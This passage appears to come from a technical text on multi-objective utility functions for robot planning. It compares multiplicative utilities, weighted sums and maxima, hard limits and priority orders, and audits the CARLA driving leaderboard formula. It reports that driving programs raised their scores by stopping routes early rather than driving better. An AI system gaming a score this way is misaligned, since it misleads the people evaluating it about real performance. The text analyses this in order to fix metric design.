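Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use exponential utility to approximate goals that would otherwise require tracking a running total, such as minimising the chance of missing a deadline. They show that the best policy changes only at certain values of the coefficient, as it does at 0.082 for the gate. Their algorithm finds all these policies, and the planner picks one using an upper bound on the chance of failure. They report strong results, including on an inventory problem, and expect the approximation to work best when costs vary in small increments, which is when tracking totals is hardest. But the chosen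 policy ignores the time used, so the robot can't take the ramp at minute 38 and the lift at minute 42.

### When a multiplicative function splits into steps

The robot still has to track how much time it has used if an exponential time curve is one term in a weighted sum. After a long delay, each extra minute lowers utility more than before, while each euro of damage lowers it by the same amount. The robot should then accept more damage to save a minute.

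The multiplicative form can avoid this problem because it multiplies the terms for damage, time and energy. If each term 1 + Kkᵢuᵢ is exponential in the total for its attribute, the product is exponential in a weighted sum of the totals, and each step contributes one factor.

Take the operator with constants of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, for whom K is −0.29. Each term equals 1 at the worst level of its attribute. At the best level, the terms are 0.83 for damage, 0.91 for time and 0.94 for energy. If they are exponential in between, then

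1 + Ku = 0.71 × exp(0.0000188D + 0.0015(T − 10) + 0.00015(E − 100)),

where D, T and E are total damage, time and energy. Because K is negative, the planner maximises expected utility by minimising the expected value of this expression. A leg that takes 5 minutes and uses 40 watt-hours multiplies it by about 1.013, and 1,000 euros of damage multiplies it by another 1.019. The robot does not have to track any of the totals.

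In return, the operator can no longer choose the curves, because the constants determine them. This function treats a 50-50 chance of 0 or 10,000 euros of damage as equivalent to 5,200 euros of damage for sure, and a 50-50 chance of 10 or 70 minutes as equivalent to 41 minutes for sure. It also fixes the exchange rate at about 79 euros per minute throughout the run. In effect, the operator converts everything to euros at constant rates and applies a constant aversion to risk to the total cost. An analyst using this shortcut should first ask whether the operator agrees with those equivalents.

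When K is positive, the terms can be exponential only if the operator is risk-seeking on every attribute. The operator with K = 1.10 is risk-averse on damage and time, so that operator's function does not split into steps. The time curve is exponential, but 1 + Kk₂u₂ is a constant minus an exponential, which does not factorise.

### The utility of a run and the utility of an average

In the earlier plan, half the runs score (1, 0) for damage and time, and half score (0, 1). If utility is the product of the two scores, every run has utility 0, so the expected utility is 0. But multiplying the average scores, 0.5 and 0.5, gives 0.25.

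Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where programs learn policies by trial and error, call the first figure the "expected scalarised return" and the second the "scalarised expected return". The two are always equal if utility is a weighted sum of linear terms. Otherwise, they can rank policies differently.

Mertens and colleagues give an example of each. A patient who will have a treatment once should care about the expected utility of its result. A company that processes many videos a day may care about its average power use, speed and delay, and so about the utility of those averages.

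The choice depends on what counts as an outcome. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, observe that an outcome could be the state after one plan or the whole history of an agent's life. If the operator judges a year by the product of its average scores, the outcome is the year. With n independent runs, the year's expected utility is 0.25 × (1 − 1/n), which is 0 for one run, 0.125 for two and 0.2475 for a hundred. The utility of the average is a good approximation when there are many runs and the operator cares about their averages. It is the wrong measure if each late delivery spoils a batch of samples, because a punctual delivery the next day doesn't restore them.

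The robot's operator may need to evaluate both individual runs and the whole year, because the researchers experience delays one run at a time and the station's promise to cut energy use probably concerns its annual total.

The two readings can also call for different kinds of policy. Kim and colleagues give a two-step example in which utility is the sum of the logarithms of two totals, so it ranks results by the product of those totals. A first-step reward of (1, 1), followed by a choice between (8, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 8), reproduces their published scores.

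| Choice | Final totals | Product for each run | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (9, 1) | 9 | 9 |
| Second action | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Third action | (1, 9) | 9 | 9 |
| First or third at random | (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 9 | 25 |

An agent that maximises the expected utility of each run takes the second action. One that maximises the utility of the averages picks at random between the first and third. No weighted sum of the totals favours the second action, because at least one of the others always scores higher. The right choice again depends on past results. If the first step gives (2, 0) instead, the products for the three actions are 0, 15 and 16, so the third action becomes best for a single run.

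An operator who cares about single runs has no reason to randomise, since a random choice between two options can't have a higher expected utility than the better of the two. If a planner outputs a coin toss between a slow, safe route and a fast, dangerous one, it may be applying the utility function to average outcomes by mistake.

### Learning policies for curved utilities

Recent work has made both objectives easier to learn, though much of the evidence comes from the researchers who developed the methods. The utility of an average is hard to estimate from a few runs. In the earlier example, multiplying the average scores from ten runs gives 0.225 on average, but the true figure is 0.25. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this bias for concave utility functions, those with diminishing returns. Its method imitates the effect of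 large batches of runs while using far fewer runs on average. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Earlier methods needed a larger increase because of the bias.

Kim and colleagues developed a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, which is useful when experiments could damage the robot. It tracks totals and uses the step rewards described above. It can also combine the two objectives by applying curves to each run's totals, averaging the results, and applying another curve to the averages. The robot's operator could use this to score delay run by run and energy by its average.

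Mertens and colleagues compared the objectives in an invented company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity (70, 25 or 10) times one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus some noise. Utility drops sharply at a daily dose of about 25 or a monthly dose of about 400. When the program scored each day separately, it mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills. When it maximised the expected utility of a month, it rotated them so that everyone's monthly dose ended up near 400. When it maximised the utility of average results, it protected the two most skilled workers by letting the third take a higher dose. A fourth program, which multiplied daily, monthly and long-run utilities, gave the third worker the most toxic task even more often.

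The experiment illustrates the differences but does not measure them reliably, because each objective had its own learning algorithm and the researchers ran each algorithm with only three random seeds. The rotating policy was also not the best one for its own objective. Under the monthly formula, a worker with a dose of 400 has a utility of 0.5, so three such workers score 1.5 in total. Leaving the least skilled worker on the most toxic task all month gives doses of about 188, 120 and 1,680 before noise, for a total of about 1.98. The algorithm therefore probably explains part of the difference. The higher score also shows a problem with the utility function, since adding the workers' utilities lets the safety of two people make up for serious harm to the third.

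## Weighted sums, weighted maxima and hard limits in planning

Many roboticists object to weighted sums because they never select some sensible plans, whatever the weights. The main alternatives are a weighted maximum, a limit on one attribute and a strict order of priority.

### Plans that no weights select

A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is better on one attribute without being worse on another. The Pareto-optimal plans form the Pareto front. Suppose the robot has three plans, each with known damage in hundreds of euros and known delay in minutes.

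| Plan | Damage | Delay | Sum, weights of 0.5 | Maximum, weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

All three plans are Pareto-optimal, and the planner picks the one with the lowest weighted sum. If damage has weight w and delay has weight 1 − w, the slow plan scores 10(1 − w), the fast plan 10w and the middle plan 6. The slow and fast plans' scores add up to 10, so one of them is always 5 or less, and the planner never picks the middle plan.

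A graph with damage on one axis and delay on the other shows why. Plans with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimising the sum means sliding that line towards the origin until it touches only the last plan. The middle plan lies behind the line that joins the other two, so the sliding line always passes it before reaching the last plan. A middle plan at (4, 4) would lie in front of the joining line and win at equal weights. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general rule. A sum with positive weights always selects a Pareto-optimal plan, but every Pareto-optimal plan is certain to win for some weights only if the front is convex, which roughly means that it bulges towards the origin.

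With a weighted sum, a small change in the weights can also switch the choice from one extreme to the other. With a weight of 0.49 on damage, the robot takes the fast plan, and with 0.51 it takes the slow one. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found the same switching on a nonconvex Pareto front. In a similar test in *SURF* (2026), evenly spaced weights produced only two distinct solutions with a weighted sum, but 16 with a weighted maximum.

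The weighted sum rejects the middle plan because its terms are linear, not because it adds them. If the operator squares each cost before adding, the middle plan scores 36 + 36 = 72 and the others score 100. Following a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends linear formulas partly on the grounds that the designer can make individual terms nonlinear and still combine them linearly. Linear formulas are also easier to interpret, and the framework's method of fitting weights depends on them. But a nonlinear function of a run's total forces the planner to track that total, as the previous section explained, so this solution loses much of a sum's convenience.

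### The weighted maximum

Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, proposed scoring a plan by its largest weighted cost. For costs f₁ to fₙ, the planner minimises

max(w₁f₁, …, wₙfₙ) + ρ(f₁ + … + fₙ),

where ρ is a very small positive number. The second term breaks ties. Without it, and with equal weights, a plan costing (6, 6) would tie with one costing (6, 3), which is clearly better.

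This formula can select every Pareto-optimal plan. Wilde and colleagues take this result from the optimisation literature, and it can be proved as follows when the number of plans is finite. Take a Pareto-optimal plan with costs a and b, and set the weights to 1/a and 1/b, so that its weighted maximum is 1. A plan with a lower maximum would be better on both costs, which is impossible. A plan with the same maximum would be no worse on either cost, so it must have the same costs. A small enough ρ does not change which plan is selected. If one of the costs is 0, a large enough weight on that attribute has the same effect. In the example, the formula selects the middle plan whenever the weight on damage is between 0.375 and 0.625.

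Wilde and colleagues also claim that a weighted sum misses some plans whenever at least one cost function is not convex and continuous. This claim is too strong, because whether a sum misses plans depends on the shape of the Pareto front. If two non-convex cost functions are identical, for example, they have the same best plan, and any weighted sum finds it. But the problem is common in navigation, because a robot can pass an obstacle on either side but can't average the two routes.

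The weighted maximum makes planning much harder when the planner searches a network of points, because the planner can't add up scores leg by leg. Suppose one leg has a weighted damage of 3 and a weighted energy use of 0, and the next has 0 and 3. Each leg has a maximum of 3, but the path through both totals 3 for damage and 3 for energy use, so its maximum is 3, not 6. The change is minor when the planner adjusts the shape of a continuous trajectory, since it can minimise a number t and require every weighted attribute to be at most t.

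Wilde and colleagues prove that this path problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem, that of deciding whether any path keeps the total of every cost within a given limit. If all the weights are 1, finding the path with the lowest maximum shows whether such a path exists, so a fast method for the first problem would also solve the second.

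Their own algorithm discards a partial path only if another path to the same point beats it on all costs. They then ran simulations with 200 random sets of weights for each problem. In the table, "largest gap" is the greatest distance from any point on the front to the nearest plan found, and "coverage" is the share of possible cost combinations that at least one of the plans found matches or beats.

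| Problem | Formula | Distinct plans | Largest gap | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing two obstacles | Sum | 9 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | Maximum | 17 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Driving near another car | Sum | 22 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| | Maximum | 29 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Network, total closeness to obstacles | Sum | 11 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| | Maximum | 40 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Network, closest approach to obstacles | Sum | 6 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
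| | Maximum | 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In another 1,000 trials on a network of 2,000 points, the planner was limited to 50 partial paths per point. The results were within about 0.1 per cent of the best possible score. Planning took on average 250 times as long as an ordinary shortest-path search, but less than three seconds. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance cut this to less than half a second.

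The maximum reaches more plans in these simulations, but no operator chose between the plans, so the results don't show that anyone would want the additional ones. Coverage in the driving problem hardly changed. Wilde and colleagues also say that finding suitable weights for the maximum remains a challenge.

### Faster planners and wider use

Kalavadia, Dutta, Smith and a fourth researcher later made the search faster in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026). Planning with a weighted sum may find each piece of a path even when it can't find the whole path, so their program removes a stretch of the current path, replans it with a weighted sum, and repeats this with different stretches and weights.

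On large two-objective mazes, the average planning time fell from 41.4 seconds to 9.1, with scores about 0.7 per cent worse than the best possible. With three objectives it fell from 84.5 seconds to 6.9, with an error of 2.7 per cent. For a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, it fell from 1,048 seconds to 2.7. The paper claims a gain of one to two orders of magnitude, but the gain was smaller than that on the two-objective mazes (about 4.5 times) and larger for the arm (about 390 times).

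The faster planner found 52 distinct plans in a two-objective test, compared with 15 for the sum. With three objectives it found 53 compared with 37, but coverage rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. Kalavadia and colleagues also prove that, with n objectives and the same weights, the plan a sum selects has a weighted maximum at most n times the lowest possible. In the three-plan example the ratio is 5/3. Choosing the weights that bring a sum as close as possible to the maximum is NP-hard.

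Reinforcement learning researchers usually call the weighted maximum Chebyshev or Tchebycheff scalarisation. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) compares three ways of combining objectives in reinforcement learning and recommends this one. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version worked most reliably on fronts that were far from convex. But the smoothed version measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best achievable level of every objective. That point isn't known before training, so *GraphAllocBench* had to use an estimate that changed as training went on.

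### Tossing a coin between the outer plans

Supporters of weighted sums reply that if the robot tosses a coin between the slow and fast plans, its average cost is (5, 5), which is lower than (6, 6) for both attributes.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that this works in general. For any plan that no weighted sum selects, some random mixture of plans that weighted sums do select is at least as good on average for every attribute, so a planner that may randomise never needs the rest of the Pareto front. Randomising isn't always necessary. In an example the survey adapts from a 1982 paper by White, an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two beats always taking the third if the discount factor is above 0.5.

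*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses this result to criticise the habit of treating the whole Pareto front as the solution. The front is often too large to compute, and many of its plans may have little utility for the user. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses randomisation, because random policies can reach average results that no fixed policy can.

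However, half the runs result in (0, 10), half in (10, 0), and none in (5, 5). The average therefore decides the choice only if the operator cares about averages or has a linear utility function. According to the survey, choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate. An operator who cares only about annual totals can let the robot alternate between the outer plans. If the samples survive a six-minute delay but not a ten-minute one, the operator may prefer the middle plan every time.

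Expected utility can represent both operators. With linear penalties and equal weights, the toss has an average penalty of 5 and the middle plan has a penalty of 6, so ignoring the middle plan loses nothing. With squared penalties, the middle plan is better, at 72 against 100 for the toss. An operator who wants the middle plan on a single run therefore has a curved utility function, and a linear sum is the wrong formula for that operator.

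### What a weighted maximum implies about gambles

The operator could use the weighted maximum as the curved function, so that the robot minimises the average of each run's maximum. This implies odd attitudes to risk. Suppose both weights are 1, with damage in hundreds of euros and delay in minutes. With no damage, an even chance of no delay or a ten-minute delay is as bad as a certain five-minute delay. With 600 euros of damage, the same gamble has a maximum of 6 or 10, so it is as bad as a certain eight-minute delay. With 1,000 euros of damage, any delay up to ten minutes makes no difference. Delay is therefore not utility independent of damage, which rules out the additive, multiplicative and multilinear forms.

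An operator who uses the weighted maximum also prefers harms that occur together. An even chance of (0, 0) or (10, 10) has an average maximum of 5, while an even chance of (0, 10) or (10, 0) has an average of 10. The operator would therefore choose the stormy site in the earlier example, like the operator with a positive K. Someone who chose this formula because it favours balanced plans may not expect it to favour a gamble in which either everything goes well or everything goes badly. A multiplicative function with a negative K and suitably curved terms could favour the middle plan and avoid that gamble.

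If the operator applies the maximum to average costs instead, the robot tosses the coin, because the toss scores 5 and the middle plan scores 6.

The weighted maximum is more convincing as a way to search for plans. A planner can use it to collect candidates from the whole front, and the operator can then compare them with a utility function based on answers about gambles. The work of Wilde and colleagues does not require the formula to describe anyone's attitude to risk.

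### A limit on damage

A planner can also set a limit on damage and minimise a weighted sum of time and energy among the plans that meet it. If the limit is 600 euros and the plans use equal energy, the robot takes the middle plan, because the fast plan breaks the limit and the slow plan takes longer. *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) explains that varying such limits can reach parts of the front that weighted sums miss, although doing so usually takes more computing.

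With only a hard limit on damage, the planner ignores any damage below the limit. The robot would accept a 600-euro repair to save six seconds, but it would refuse a 601-euro repair even to save an hour. Few operators would want one euro to make that much difference. Keeping damage in the weighted sum as well partly solves this, because the planner then weighs damage below the limit against the other attributes.

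The operator must also decide whether the limit applies to average damage or to the damage in every run. On the short route across the yard, a 10 per cent chance of an 8,000-euro collision means average damage of 800 euros per run. The route is therefore allowed under a 1,000-euro limit on average damage, but ruled out if the same limit applies to every run.

Planners often enforce a limit on an average with a multiplier, λ. They minimise delay + λ × damage and adjust λ until the plan meets the limit. In the three-plan example, the robot takes the fast plan if λ is below 1 and the slow plan if it is above 1. At λ = 1, the fast and slow plans both score 10 and the middle plan scores 12. The robot can then meet an average limit of 600 euros by taking the fast plan 60 per cent of the time and the slow plan otherwise, with an average delay of four minutes. Here, λ = 1 means that raising the limit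 by 100 euros would cut the average delay by one minute.

The multiplier λ is therefore a weight that the planner calculates from the limit rather than taking from the operator. If every attractive plan already meets the limit, λ is 0. If no plan can meet it, λ grows without bound. If the robot is not allowed to randomise, no value of λ selects the middle plan, so the planner has to check the limit directly.

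A weight fixes the exchange rate between damage and time and lets the amount of damage vary, while a limit fixes the amount and lets the rate vary. Setting a separate limit at each site can therefore be wasteful. Suppose a second site has only two plans, one with no damage and a 30-minute delay, the other with 1,000 euros of damage and no delay. With a limit of 600 euros of average damage at each site, the average delays are 4 and 12 minutes, for a total of 1,200 euros and 16 minutes. To avoid 100 euros of damage, the robot accepts one minute of delay at the first site and three at the second. If the operator instead sets a single rate of two minutes per 100 euros, the robot takes the slow plan at the first site and the fast plan at the second, which reduces the total to 1,000 euros and 10 minutes.

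This argument assumes that one operator bears all the losses. If the harm falls on different people at each site, a separate limit for each site protects each group from suffering extra harm for the sake of savings elsewhere, which may be worth the extra delay.

### A strict order of priority

With a strict order of priority (a lexicographic order), the robot compares two plans on the most important cost, and on the next only if they tie. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) defines the best plan as one that no other plan beats in this comparison. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes the usual way to find it. The planner minimises the first cost, adds a constraint that keeps that cost at its minimum, minimises the second cost, and so on.

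A priority order puts any reduction in the first attribute ahead of any reduction in the second at every level, whereas a hard limit does so only above the limit. If damage comes first, the robot takes the slow plan, and if delay comes first, it takes the fast one. It can choose the middle plan only if the operator treats some differences in the first attribute as ties, such as differences of up to 600 euros when damage comes first or up to six minutes when delay does, which turns the order back into a limit.

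Supporters of ranking objectives argue that people often know which objective matters more without knowing by how much. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) gives the example of putting safety before energy when robots work near people. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the order change with the situation and tests the idea on a mobile robot. It also warns that ranking objectives often depends on experts' subjective judgments and has serious ethical implications.

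Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, favour priority orders for automated vehicles because weights depend heavily on the situation and are easy to misinterpret. But they identify two drawbacks of priority orders. First, a trivial difference in the top-priority cost overrides everything below it, so a plan with costs (3.005, 100) beats one with costs (3.006, 2). Second, when costs vary continuously, a single number generally can't represent the order, which rules out standard planning programs.

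One solution is to round each cost to a few levels. In one example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle and must avoid a collision, make progress and stay in its lane, in that order of priority. Collisions have levels 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6 and lane-keeping 0 to 3. The program shifts the levels' binary digits, which multiplies them by powers of two, and adds the results into one score. Here, multiplying by 32, 4 and 1 is enough to preserve the priorities. Briefly leaving the lane to pass, with levels (0, 1, 1), scores 5. Staying in the lane and making little progress, (0, 5, 0), scores 20, and a collision, (1, 4, 0), scores 48.

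This turns the priority order into a weighted sum of rounded costs. The sum preserves the order because each cost has a maximum level, so the worst progress and lane-keeping together score 27 and can never outweigh a collision. Rounding removes most trivial differences, but a difference of 0.001 can still decide the result if it crosses a boundary between levels.

Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, object that sums give objectives a finite exchange rate. Fixed weights can enforce a priority only if the designer knows how large each cost can get, and a long delivery route can cross far more lawn than a short one. Their delivery robot must first avoid kerbs it can't climb and then, if possible, keep off lawns. A pretrained program proposes paths, and their method adjusts each one in small steps against the direction

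∇f + λ∇g,

where ∇f and ∇g are the directions in which the lawn cost and the kerb cost rise fastest. If reducing the lawn cost also reduces the kerb cost fast enough, λ is 0. Otherwise, λ rises just enough to make the kerb cost fall at the required rate. Each step therefore uses a weighted sum, but the method recalculates the weight every time.

They compared this method with the three best of 12 weighted-sum settings on 60 simulated deliveries, running each version three times.

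| Average for 60 deliveries | No adjustment | Weighted sums | Priority method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 44.3 | 49.7–51.0 | 56.0 |
| Deliveries that failed at a kerb or step | 12.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 2.0 |
| Metres driven on lawn per delivery | 9.24 | 6.34–6.84 | 2.60 |
| Metres driven per delivery | 27.2 | 27.4–27.7 | 36.9 |

The priority method did better on both ranked objectives, but its routes were about nine metres longer. Some of the extra distance may come from completing more deliveries. The rest comes from the ranking, which puts keeping off the grass above progress towards the door. An operator who cares about delay or battery charge might prefer to cross a little more lawn. The test also suited the method, because Jia and How chose deliveries where the direct route usually crossed a lawn or a high step, and where a pavement route was always available.

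The advantage disappeared in tests with a robot arm, where the sizes of the costs varied less. The priority method succeeded in 81 per cent of trials and a tuned weighted sum in 78 per cent, but Jia and How do not consider the difference meaningful. In a separate task with fixed obstacles, both methods reached the same best performance. The weighted sum needed a weight close to 1 to do so, while the priority method kept a 100 per cent success rate as its main setting varied from 0.1 to 1,000.

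## Checking a finished score: lessons from simulated driving

Many scores never go through the tests and questions described so far. A designer writes down a formula, picks some weights and adjusts them until the results look reasonable. An operator who did answer every question may still have made mistakes. In either case, an analyst can audit the finished formula in four steps:

1. Work out the exchange rates that the formula implies.
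2. Find the probability of an accident at which acting scores the same as doing nothing.
3. Compare the scores of whole runs, two at a time, with people's judgement of the same runs.
4. Look for the cheapest way to get a high score.

The CARLA leaderboard is a good test case because its formula is public and many research groups have tried to score well on it. It ranks programs that drive simulated cars along set routes through traffic in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for a route as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for every infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian and runs one red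 light scores 100 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 35. Other penalties cover slow driving, timeouts and leaving the road. A program's final score is its average over all routes.

### Exchange rates

On an otherwise clean run, hitting a pedestrian lowers the score as much as leaving out half of the route. Running a red light is equivalent to leaving out 30 per cent of it, and running a stop sign to leaving out 20 per cent. Because the penalty factors multiply, the trade-off between any two infractions is constant. One pedestrian collision lowers the score as much as running about 1.9 red lights (ln 0.5 / ln 0.7) or about 3.1 stop signs.

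These rates are easier to judge in money. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests expressing as many attributes as possible in a currency, and notes that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip is worth 20 dollars to the passenger. Under the driving score, a collision with a pedestrian then costs 10 dollars. If only one such collision in 100 were fatal, the deaths alone would cost an average of 116,000 dollars per collision.

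If people use the score only to rank programs in a simulator, the organisers could fairly reply that nobody gets hurt. That defence is weaker when researchers train programs to maximise the score or something close to it.

If a formula leaves out an attribute, the exchange rate for that attribute is zero. The driving score counts collisions but not how hard the car hits, so brushing against a pedestrian at walking pace gets the same penalty as a fatal impact. A formula can also count one mistake twice. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) reports that many timeouts and blocked cars result directly from an earlier collision. If a car hits another vehicle and then times out, its score is multiplied by both penalty factors, 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and it may lose the rest of the route as well.

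### The risk at which acting equals doing nothing

This step requires a score for doing nothing, which designers often forget to work out. Take the delivery robot with weights of 0.6 for damage, 0.3 for time and 0.1 for energy, and straight-line curves. Suppose that if it stays in its dock, a technician carries the samples over by minute 70. Staying then gets full marks for damage and energy and none for time, for a score of 0.70. A trip that can end only in the best or the worst possible outcome is therefore worth taking if the chance of the worst is below 30 per cent.

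The three attributes also leave out the technician's work. An undamaged delivery that takes 70 minutes and uses 500 watt-hours scores 0.60, less than staying in the dock. That ranking is right only if the technician's trip doesn't matter.

On the CARLA leaderboard, a parked car scores 0 because the score, like the pure product described earlier, is 0 when none of the route is completed. The infraction factors listed above never reach 0, so a car that completes any of its route scores more than a parked one, even if it hits several pedestrians. By this score, parking is never the better choice, however high the risk of collision.

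The comparison is more informative for a car that is already on its way. If the car has completed a fraction x of the route without an infraction and stops, it scores 100x. If it drives on to the end and has a probability p of hitting one pedestrian, it scores 100 − 50p on average. The two are equal when

p = 2(1 − x).

With 10 per cent of the route left, the car should therefore accept any chance of hitting a pedestrian below 20 per cent. To drive the last 100 metres of a 10-kilometre route, it should accept a chance of up to 2 per cent. Before the halfway point, it should accept even a certain collision. Earlier infractions don't change these limits, because they multiply both scores by the same factor.

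### Pairs of whole runs

The table compares four pairs of results under version 2.0. Where there are two routes, the score is their average.

| First result | Score | Second result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes, hits a pedestrian | 50 | Stops safely after 45% of the route | 45 |
| Finishes, hits a pedestrian | 50 | Finishes, runs two red lights | 49 |
| Two finished routes, one clean and one with two pedestrian collisions | 62.5 | Two finished routes with one pedestrian collision each | 50 |
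| Two routes, both abandoned halfway | 50 | Two routes, one finished and one never started | 50 |

Most people would presumably prefer the second result in the first two rows. In the third row, the car hits two pedestrians either way. The formula favours having both collisions on one route because the second collision halves a score that the first has already halved. An operator who thinks every injury matters equally would have no preference.

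The fourth row adapts an example from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The paper describes a ride service that cancels half of its trips as preferable to one that always drops passengers halfway to their destination. A score that gives equal credit for every metre can't distinguish between the two services.

### The cheapest way to score well

The first two steps already suggest that stopping early can pay. To find out when, let I be the infraction factor that a car would have after the full route. If infractions accumulate evenly, the factor after a fraction x of the route is I^x, and the score is

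100x × I^x.

The slope of this curve is 100 × I^x × (1 + x ln I), which is zero at x = −1/ln I. That point comes before the end of the route if I is below 1/e, or about 0.37. A car with I = 0.1 gets its highest score, 16 points, by stopping after 43 per cent of the route. It would score 10 if it finished.

Each extra kilometre adds a smaller percentage to the distance covered than the last, while the infractions on that kilometre always reduce the score by the same percentage. Two collisions with other vehicles would leave a car with a penalty factor of roughly 0.37. A program expected to finish a full route with a lower factor than that would score higher by stopping before the end.

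Real infractions happen at random, but the formula still holds if they occur independently and at a constant rate, with I as the average factor over many full routes. If pedestrian collisions are the only infractions, stopping early raises the average score when the car would hit more than two pedestrians per full route on average.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, did this analysis and tested it with TransFuser++, a program that drives from camera images and laser scans. Their formula uses the infraction factor per kilometre. On routes that average about 10.3 kilometres, stopping early raises the score if that factor is below 0.907, because 0.907 multiplied by itself about ten times is 0.37. They estimated a factor of 0.43 per kilometre for their program, which puts the best stopping point at 1.18 kilometres. Because this was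 only an estimate, they made the car stop after 1.5 kilometres.

| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town left out | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town left out | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

With data from all towns, the program raised its score more than fivefold by driving one sixth as far, without driving any better. The scores are lower than the products of the averages beside them (68.5 × 0.04 is 2.7, for example) because the leaderboard multiplies the two values for each route before averaging. A car that gets further on a route usually commits more infractions, so high completion and a high factor rarely occur together.

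On the leaderboard's secret test routes, the best program that Zimmerlin and colleagues list scored 6.9 and completed only 18.1 per cent of the distance. They conclude that all the good entries stopped early, whether or not their designers intended it. The top three entries had infraction factors between 0.42 and 0.50, fairly close to the 0.37 that the derivation predicts at the best stopping point. But low completion is weak evidence that a program stopped on purpose, because a car that gets stuck after a crash also completes little of its route. Small differences in rank also mean little, because scores differed by over 1 point when Zimmerlin and colleagues resubmitted an identical program, and only 1.3 points separated the first and second entries.

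They propose multiplying completion by the infraction factor per kilometre instead of the factor for the whole distance. For a car with a steady infraction rate, the score then rises in proportion to distance, so driving farther always raises it. The change also shrinks the penalty for each infraction, so hitting one pedestrian on a 10-kilometre route would lower the score by 7 per cent instead of 50. They suggest lowering the factors to compensate, and in one test they used 0.1 for a pedestrian, which would bring the loss to about 21 per cent.

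### What version 2.1 changed

The organisers chose a different solution. In a notice about version 2.1, which came into use in March 2025, CARLA explains that participants had stopped trying to finish routes and were looking for the best moment to stop. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* keeps completion as it was but replaces the product of factors with

1 / (1 + weighted number of infractions).

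A pedestrian collision has a weight of 1.0, a collision with a vehicle 0.7, a collision with a fixed object 0.6, running a red light 0.4 and running a stop sign 0.25. If infractions accumulate evenly and the full route has a weighted infraction count of c, stopping after a fraction x of the route gives a score of 100x/(1 + cx). The score always rises with x, so a car that has to choose its stopping point in advance should choose the end of the route.

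| Pedestrian collisions on a finished route | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 33 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 5 | 3 | 17 |

The new formula removes the reason to stop by letting the car keep more of its score after repeated infractions. A second pedestrian collision leaves the car with a third of its score, compared with a quarter in version 2.0. Although CARLA describes the new penalty as linear, only the weighted count of infractions is. The score depends on the reciprocal of that count, so each further collision still removes fewer points than the one before.

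Repeating the audit gives mixed results. A run with two red lights now scores 56, so it correctly beats one with a pedestrian collision, which scores 50. A run with three red lights scores 45, so it still loses. In the third pair of runs above, two collisions on one route now score 67 instead of 62.5, while one on each route still scores 50, so the formula favours concentrated harm even more strongly.

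The acceptable risk now depends on what the car has already done. If s is its weighted count so far, driving on and stopping score the same when

p = (2 + s)(1 − x).

Under this score, a car with 10 per cent of the route left should accept up to a 20 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian if its record is clean, and up to 40 per cent if it has already hit two pedestrians. Few people would want a car to become less careful because it had already hurt someone.

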